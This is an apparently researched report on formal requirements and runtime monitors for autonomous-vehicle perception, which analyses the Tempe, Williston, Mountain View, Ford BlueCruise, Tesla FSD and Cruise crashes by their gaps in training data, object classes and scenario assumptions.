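One rule says that if the same car appears in two nearby frames, its two boxes must overlap by at least a tenth, because a car moves only a little between those frames. Another says that if the software detects an object with high confidence and the object then disappears while away from the edge of the image, something else must be hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran this second rule on the human labels in KITTI and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of its 21 sequences. Developers can therefore use rules like these to find mistakes in the data that they train and score detectors on.

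Checking takes longer when a scene contains more objects. For the rule about vanishing objects, going from 20 to 40 objects raised the time to check 25 frames from 2.4 to 20 seconds. That is acceptable for recordings but far too slow for a moving car.

Written rules could also be part of a contract. In *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) point out that carmakers and their suppliers have no clear, formal way to exchange requirements for perception. For example, Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether a classifier must handle every object within lidar range or every object above a certain size in the image. Tesla bought its camera software from Mobileye. If a requirement had listed the views of a truck that the software had to recognise, both companies would have seen what was missing.

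### Monitors in a moving car

A monitor that runs while the car is driving has to keep up with the sensors. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents such a monitor and tests it in a driving simulator with two rules. The first requires that any object detected with over 80% confidence, away from the edges of the image, was also detected in the previous frame with over 70% confidence. The second requires an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. In one simulated scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset.

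Checking a frame took about 7 microseconds with two objects and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough for a sensor that delivers ten frames a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. However, going from five objects to ten made the checks roughly 30 to 40 times slower, and a city street can easily contain more than ten objects. The experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show how many perception errors the monitor would catch.

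In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) measured how often alarms from model assertions were right. A model assertion is a short program that checks a model's inputs and outputs for signs of a mistake. The researchers wrote assertions for objects that flicker in and out of a video, objects that appear only briefly, three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, and lidar and camera detections that disagree. Each took fewer than 60 lines of code. They then inspected 50 random alarms from each assertion.

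| Assertion | Alarms that pointed to a real model error |
|---|---|
| Object flickers | 96% |
| Object appears briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicles overlap | 100% |
| Lidar and camera disagree | 98% |

The model was very confident when it made some of these errors, so a check that looked only for low confidence would have missed them. The figures do not show how many errors produced no alarm. Not every real error is dangerous, either. For example, it seldom matters if the detection of a parked car on the far side of the street flickers.

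The assertions can also correct some errors. If an object's class changes, the program can replace the odd label with the object's most common one and use the result for training. Retraining on automatic corrections of flickering objects raised a detector's score on night-time street video from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without any new human labels. The most common label would still have been wrong for Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software labelled her only as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other".

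Kang and colleagues could not use the flicker assertion on nuScenes, which has only two labelled frames per second. At that rate, the 1.1 seconds in which Herzberg's label alternated several times would have contained at most three frames.

Once a check fails, engineers still have to find out which part of the system caused the failure. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents the results of such checks in a diagnostic graph and gives several algorithms that use the graph to identify the faulty part.

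### Two rules and the Tempe timeline

The NTSB's timeline makes it possible to test two rules on the Tempe crash:

- **Stability rule:** a tracked object keeps its class or changes only to a compatible one.
- **Memory rule:** a change of class never erases an object's past positions.

If H(id, i) is the set of past positions that the software uses to predict an object's path in frame i, the memory rule is

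□ ∀id. H(id, i − 1) ⊆ H(id, i)

with an exception for positions that the software drops because they are too old.

When the software first broke the stability rule depends on what "compatible" means.

| Rule | First violation, in seconds before impact |
|---|---|
| Stability, no changes allowed | 4.2 |
| Stability, "other" may become a specific class within one second | About 3.8 |
| Stability, "other" is compatible with everything, compared with all earlier labels | 2.6 |
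| Stability, "other" is compatible with everything, compared with the last label only | 2.6 or never |
| Memory | 4.2 |

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar-based label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the software discarded the object's history. The label arguably changed earlier, at 5.2 seconds, when lidar classified as "other" an object that radar had already labelled a vehicle. But the NTSB describes this as the first lidar detection of the object, so it counts as a change only if the radar and lidar records belong to the same object.

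The second row uses Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirement and treats "other" as not yet classified. The software took 1.0 seconds to change Herzberg's label from "other" to "vehicle", right at the limit. It then violated the requirement when it first changed her label back to "other".

The last version of the stability rule might have missed the problem. The timeline does not show whether the system labeled her "vehicle" or "other" just before it labeled her "bicycle". If it was "other", every change was to or from "other", and the rule would have allowed them all.

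Every violation in the table came before the latest moment for braking under Uber's limits, about 2.1 seconds before impact. A monitor that alerted the operator 3.8 seconds before impact would have warned her 3.6 seconds earlier than Uber's software did. But she was looking at her phone, and it is uncertain how she would have responded to an alert about a label.

The memory rule would have been more useful before the crash than during it. Uber's software was designed to discard an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, so an engineer who compared the design with the rule would have found the conflict without a road test. A recording of any object whose classification changed, such as a shrub or a parked van, would also have shown it. To see the conflict in a recording, the engineer would have needed the inputs to the path prediction, because a list of objects and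 classes does not show which past positions the software is using.

### Weak points of the rules

Both rules depend on matching each object in one frame to the same object in the next. Fainekos and colleagues did this by hand in their KITTI test. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also did it by hand, and their data still mix up some objects. At Tempe this problem could have defeated both rules, because the software treated Herzberg as a new object after each change of class. If it also gave her a new identity each time, its records would contain a series of short-lived objects, each with one stable class and a complete history.

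A monitor could match objects by position instead. Herzberg walked at about 5.8 feet per second, so at ten scans a second she moved about 0.6 feet between scans. If she and the bicycle were 5.5 feet long together, the boxes around them in consecutive scans would have overlapped by almost 90%. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe such a fallback, but they also require the two boxes to have the same class. A test for class changes would have to drop that condition.

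A stable classification can also be wrong. If Uber's software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle throughout, it would have satisfied both rules but might still have predicted that she would continue along the lane. Software that labels everything "other" satisfies the stability rule, much as a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies half the specification for sorting.

False alarms would limit what a monitor could do in traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has 50 objects in view and each stays in view for ten seconds. The car then meets 18,000 objects an hour. If 1% of them break the stability rule, the monitor raises 180 alarms an hour, or three a minute. A car that braked for each one would be undriveable, and an operator would soon ignore them. False alarms from recordings are much less of a problem, because they take up only an engineer's time. In a moving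 car, the monitor could respond only to objects near the car's lane, and only gently, for example by slowing the car a little.

The most serious objection is hindsight. Choosing rules that a known crash breaks is easy, but a team in 2017 would have had to pick them from hundreds of reasonable candidates. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote 15 requirements with the Tempe crash in mind, and none of them covers how path prediction handles an object's history.

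The memory rule is less open to this objection than most. It doesn't mention bicycles or people crossing away from crosswalks, and it rests only on the fact that relabelling an object does not move it. Engineers could also have derived a similar rule from the hazard. A car needs about a second of past positions to predict that someone will step into its lane, so it must keep at least that much history for anything nearby, whatever the label. Researchers are starting to document this method in detail. A 2025 case study derived requirements for a machine-learning detection component from hazards in a highway scenario.

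Even if Uber had a good reason to discard the history, a written rule would have made its engineers defend an exception.

### A trailer that was not on the list

For Williston, the natural rule is that any large object entering the car's path triggers a response, whatever its class. Over the software's list of objects, it could read

□ ∀id. ( (Large(id) ∧ InPath(id)) → ◇(within 0.5 seconds) Response )

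The Tesla's records satisfy this formula up to the moment the car hit the truck's trailer at 74 mph. "For all" covers only the objects that the software has detected, and the NTSB found no record that it had detected the truck. A statement about all members of an empty set is automatically true, just as "every student who failed must retake the exam" is true of a class in which nobody failed.

STPL has the same limit. For most of their formulas, Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the "Object detector always detects objects." The logic can catch the error when the software detects an object in one frame and loses it in the next, but not when the software never detects the object at all.

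The rule works if it refers to objects that are actually on the road. Checking it then requires knowing what is there independently of the software, which is possible on a test track, in a simulator or in a recording that people have labelled. NHTSA's 2016 track tests, in which the Tesla never braked for a crossing vehicle, met this condition.

But the industry would have learned nothing new from such a test, because the 2011 braking project had already tried it. A binding requirement would have forced Tesla to improve the braking, keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, or state openly that the car did not meet it.

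Engineers would also have had to define "in the path". If it means the road surface ahead, a trailer with its lower edge 103 cm above the ground may not count. If it means all the space the car is about to pass through, including at roof height, the trailer counts. Tesla's statement about interruptions of the "ground plane" suggests a meaning closer to the road surface.

A rule could also apply to raw sensor signals. For example, it could require the software to add every strong radar signal from the car's path to the object list or record why it dismissed the signal. Kang and colleagues' lidar and camera assertion is similar, since it raises an alarm when one sensor detects something the other does not. If the Tesla's radar picked up the trailer and the software dismissed it, such a rule would at least have left a record for investigators. Using the rule to trigger braking would have caused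 the false braking Tesla was trying to avoid, because overhead signs and bridges produce the same disagreement between sensors. If neither sensor picked up the trailer, the rule would have had no signal to apply to.

### Requirements based on human eyesight

Another approach uses people as the standard. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) first proposed the idea, and *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) developed it. Under this approach, if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect the model's answer either.

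To apply this, they need a measure of how much an image has changed for a human viewer. They define the visual change Δv as

- 0, if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image
- 1 − VIF otherwise

VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. Hu and colleagues then showed altered photographs to about 2,000 people and estimated how large Δv could get before people did worse at recognising cars. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84. The requirement is that

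accuracy on images with Δv ≤ 0.84 ≥ accuracy on the original images

A second version requires the model to give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not the answer is correct. This version's limit for frost was 0.91.

Hu and colleagues used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to help choose eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. They tested 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. Those methods mostly try changes too small for people to notice, but a frosted image can look very different and still be easy for a person to recognise.

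These requirements can be clearly justified without reference to a past crash, but they would have helped only a little with either crash. They cover alterations to an existing image, and altering an image of a trailer's back doesn't produce an image of its side. A developer could have darkened daytime images of people pushing bicycles and required the software to give the same answer, but only after collecting such images. At Tempe, Uber's software also relied mostly on lidar, which supplies its own light. The method leaves out the checklist entries that deal with time because a change to a single image cannot represent them, so it does not test whether a label stays the same from frame to frame.

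The broader principle that a car should detect what an attentive driver can see would have covered both crashes. It is a sensible goal, but testing it also requires a list of situations.

### Situations that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, is one of two standards that appeared after the crashes and deal with incomplete lists. Hardware AI Review's *How Do You Write Good Requirements for an AI-Enabled Perception System?* explains that a system can match its specification exactly and still be unsafe because the specification was incomplete. ISO 21448 therefore sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

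People already knew about much of what went wrong in the two crashes. The engineers of the 2011 project knew that braking systems missed crossing vehicles, and Uber trained its operators for people who crossed away from crosswalks. Uber may not have known that its system could repeatedly relabel a person with a bicycle, since the investigators did not report whether the company had seen this before. ISO 21448 would have helped with the known hazards only if the people who wrote the requirements had learned of them.

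Unknown situations are harder, but formal rules can help find them. Engineers can check thousands of hours of recordings against a rule such as the stability rule and look at what breaks it, without having to guess beforehand that the cause will be a bicycle. They can also use a method called spatial timed automata to find every stretch of a recording in which a spatial pattern lasts long enough, such as a pedestrian staying in a danger zone for at least half a second. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route thousands of times, so a search for people in the road away from crosswalks would probably have found many.

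UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the safety organisation UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It does not set a pass mark for recognising pedestrians, so the developer has to propose one and defend it. Because some of the argument's assumptions will turn out to be false, the standard also requires the developer to monitor indicators once the vehicles are in use. One indicator could be the number of label changes per tracked object. If that number rose on a new route or after dark, the developer would have reason to investigate before anyone was hurt.

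## Do later crashes show the same gaps?

Some later crashes show the same gaps. Investigators documented assumptions about driving scenarios behind two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024 and a robotaxi's collision with a pedestrian in 2023. None of the later investigations identified a gap in training data like the one NHTSA described after Williston. In several cases, a distracted driver, excessive speed or a damaged barrier also explains much of the harm.

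### Lane lines that led to a barrier

On March 23, 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its 38-year-old driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* places the crash on US Highway 101, where an exit lane splits off to the left. A gore area, a widening strip between painted lines where nobody is supposed to drive, separated the exit lane from the through lanes. It ended at a crash attenuator, a device that absorbs some of the impact before a car reaches the concrete behind it.

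The Tesla treated the gore area much like a lane. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* quotes the NTSB as saying that the car "lost acquisition of lane lines" and began following lines that led to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it was nearly centred in the gore area and tracking the lines on both sides. The NTSB's probable cause included Autopilot steering into the gore area "due to system limitations" and a distracted driver. At Williston and Tempe, by contrast, the probable causes were all human failures.

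Judging from what the car did, the software may have assumed that the space between two clear lines is a lane, which would be a scenario assumption. The gore area's lines were 8 inches wide, wider than ordinary lane lines, so a developer could have required the software to tell the two apart.

The car also failed to respond to the barrier. According to CollisionWeek (2020), it had been following another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph. It began to steer left 5.9 seconds before impact, about 560 feet from the attenuator. At 3.9 seconds before impact and 375 feet away, the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the car began to accelerate from 61.9 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. No collision warning sounded, and the automatic braking did not activate.

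A car braking at 1 g can stop from 62 mph in about 130 feet, so this one still had plenty of room. Instead it accelerated to 71 mph. Because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, this added about a third to the energy of the impact ((71 / 61.9)² ≈ 1.32). The barrier was stationary and was not a vehicle, two likely reasons for a braking system designed around traffic to ignore it. The timeline shows that the car did not respond, but not what its sensors registered.

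The damaged attenuator probably made the crash worse. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph eleven days earlier, and that the state had not repaired it. The Prius driver had no major injuries. The two crashes may have differed in other ways, but a working attenuator might have saved the Tesla driver whatever the software did.

### Stopped cars on fast roads

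BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode. On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., one hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another hit a stopped Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

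These were rear-end collisions, the kind that automatic braking was built to prevent. The Mach-E had also done well in tests with a stopped car ahead, but at much lower speeds.

| Test or crash with a stopped vehicle ahead | Speed |
|---|---|
| NHTSA consumer test of automatic braking | Up to 25 mph |
| IIHS test of automatic braking | Up to 25 mph (43 mph since April 2025) |
| NHTSA consumer test of collision warnings | Up to 45 mph |
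| Euro NCAP test | Up to 50 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' braking systems could handle, partly because they fell outside the test conditions. The tests had in effect set the standard, as they had for the crossing truck at Williston, but here they left out the speed of the crash rather than its type.

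Ford had also deliberately limited the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it did not slow down for a stationary vehicle. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the limit as 62 mph. Ford defined a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors had never registered as moving, so a car that braked to a stop within their view didn't count. Above the limit, whether the cruise control responded to a stopped car therefore depended on the car's tracking history. Tracking history also mattered in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software discarded it.

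Ford's reason was false positives. At long range, its software could mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The radar problem is the same as at Williston, since a stopped car and an overhead sign have the same closing speed.

The cruise control's limit did not apply to the separate emergency braking system. According to the owner's manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though it might work less well at night. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stopped vehicle at highway speed at night. That left the drivers as the only dependable protection, and the manual did not state that the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

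The design rule was explicit, with a speed limit and a stated reason, so it wasn't an implicit specification like a set of training images. The assumption behind it was that a stopped car on a fast road would be rare, or that the driver would deal with it. Ford had already confined hands-free driving to limited-access highways, the kind of restriction the NTSB had wanted from Tesla, but this didn't help because cars stop on those highways too.

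### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise recorder stored nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether its sensors detected the Honda. The Philadelphia car recorded the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the combined camera and radar data |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and well to the right |
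| 1.6 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead |
| 0.2 | The same vehicle, 26 feet ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It may have hidden them from the Ford until late, but the recording is too short to confirm this.

Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the recorded level stayed at 0. The camera never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar alone. Ford's software may have required more than that to brake, much as Tesla's had in 2016, when it required the camera and radar to agree. By then the Ford was 49 feet away, and full braking would only have reduced the impact speed from 72 mph to just over 60.

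A low-resolution camera image that the car saved from one second before impact shows a vehicle about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person beside it. The software's failure to report a threat was therefore a perception failure, but the NTSB did not trace it to training data or to a missing object class. The car was also travelling too fast for pedestrian detection, which, according to the manual, worked only up to 50 mph.

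### Drivers, speed and Ford's design

The NTSB again named the drivers first among the causes. In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen and looked ahead for no more than one of the last five seconds before the crash. The Honda's driver was heavily intoxicated, which may be why he had stopped there.

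In Philadelphia, the NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was probably also using a phone held above the steering wheel. The car's driver-monitoring camera classified her as attentive because her eyes pointed forward. Gaze direction, like the force on Tesla's steering wheel, was a poor measure of attention.

But the NTSB also listed the San Antonio car's "inability" to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. In its Williston report, it had listed automatic braking among the factors that did not affect the crash. For the Philadelphia crash, it instead cited the driver's speed, which was about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's failure to restrict that speed. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly 8 seconds to see the stopped car instead of about 5.

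Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned the system's design.

The NTSB thinks the new US braking standard would help in such crashes. It calculated that a car able to stop just in time from 62 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the same distance while traveling at 74 mph. This is probably too optimistic if the driver does nothing, because the standard requires a car to avoid the collision without the driver's help only up to 50 mph. By roughly the same calculation, a car that just meets that requirement would hit the vehicle at about 55 mph.

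NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. By January 2025, when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford's driver-assistance systems. Among the other reports, it noticed a pattern of drivers saying that the cruise control had not slowed for stopped or slow vehicles, so they or the emergency braking had to intervene. These complaints suggest that the two fatal crashes were not isolated, though they do not show how often the system failed. In June 2025, NHTSA was still asking Ford for details of the system (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

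### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is also a Level 2 system, although it handles traffic lights and turns as well as steering within a lane. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. Tesla had therefore recognised the assumption that the cameras can see the road, which is part of D in Zave and Jackson's formula.

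NHTSA suspects that the check does not work well enough. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, including a fatal crash in November 2023. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or something in the air, such as fog or dust, was impairing the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency also found further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

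Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the check the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The company has since said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

NHTSA did not attribute these failures to a shortage of training images with glare or fog, though that could explain some of them. The "data and labeling limitations" it mentioned concerned Tesla's records of crashes. Training can't restore information that a blinded camera never captured, but a second type of sensor might supply it. Radar works in glare and fog, although the Ford crashes show that adding it doesn't solve the problem of stopped cars.

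NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, which appears to be its latest official step as of early December. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports that the investigation covers more than 3 million cars, with model years up to 2026. The agency has raised concerns about FSD in poor visibility, but those concerns are not a finding of a defect.

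### A pedestrian lost to tracking

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel, so driver inattention cannot explain how one of them behaved in a crash on October 2, 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from a legal report that Cruise commissioned and the attached technical analysis. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

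| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her predicted path and the Nissan's suggest a possible collision, which the software does not consider |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
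| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software handled an unclassified object better than Uber's, which had treated such objects as stationary. It detected something ahead, treated it as a possible person, and braked without needing a stable label. But the robotaxi braked so late that it slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact. According to the technical analysis, it would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

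Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rule about vanishing objects would have required the software to treat the woman as hidden rather than gone. The software could then have slowed the car while her position was uncertain.

The car misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging the woman beneath it. Cruise had designed the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop. Pulling over may be sensible after a side impact, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not detected its wheels slipping and stopped early.

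The scenario assumption is well documented. The technical analysis listed the software's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might re-enter the car's lane as a contributing factor. It found no hardware or software fault, so the problem lay in what the system could do when working normally. Some Cruise staff defended the software by calling the situation "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but a designer does not have to foresee it to require that a car stay put after hitting something it can't identify.

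Cruise's robotaxi waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that they could have prevented the dragging if the robotaxi had waited for them, even though its software had lost track of the woman and misjudged the impact. The NTSB made a similar argument for independent safeguards at Tempe.

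The evidence is limited because Cruise paid for both reports and parts of the technical analysis are blacked out. The company also failed at first to tell some regulators about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash.

### Recent crashes with few public details

Many newer crashes are impossible to classify. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) writes that manufacturers' reports to NHTSA in July 2026 included 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe further cases from partly blacked-out federal records.

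A fatal crash that became public in October 2026 shows why it is hard to tell whether later crashes show the same gaps. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man, and that the company's data listed its driver-assistance system as engaged. The software might have misread the lane, as at Mountain View, or the driver might have turned the wheel. We can't determine which from the "engaged" status or the redacted data.

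### The cases compared

In the table, "documented" means investigators described the gap. "Inferred" means the gap is consistent with what the car did, though no investigator described it. "Absent" means the published findings contain no sign of it.

| Case | Training data | Object taxonomy | Scenario assumptions | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Documented | Inferred | Documented | Truck driver did not yield, car driver inattentive |
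| Tempe, 2018 | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Operator on her phone, braking delayed |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Absent | Inferred | Inferred | Driver distracted, attenuator damaged |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Documented | Driver distracted |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Documented | Driver impaired and speeding |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Absent | Absent | Inferred | Investigation unfinished |
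| Cruise, 2023 | Absent | Inferred | Documented | Nissan hit the woman first, car moved without waiting for remote staff |

Software marked "absent" for a gap may still have had it. An investigator can learn about a speed limit for braking from a manual or a meeting with engineers, but needs the company's help to find out what is in a training dataset. Scenario assumptions may therefore appear most often in the table partly because they are easier to document.

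The table also cannot be used to estimate how common these gaps are, because investigators do not pick crashes at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 crashes involve a perception gap, and that investigators examine 10% of those and 1% of the rest. They would examine 10 crashes with a gap and 9 without, so more than half of the investigated crashes would show a gap, although only a tenth of all crashes had one.

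Crash reporting also varies widely between manufacturers. NHTSA requires them to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Tesla filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB thinks the difference is partly due to Tesla's cars sending crash data to the company automatically. Even so, Tesla misses some crashes. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data only when airbags or similar devices had fired, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes that police record.

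Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum that its staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month afterwards, and the NTSB knew only because a police officer had asked one of its investigators about BlueCruise. Crash records also leave out every time such a system recognised a stopped car in time and braked.
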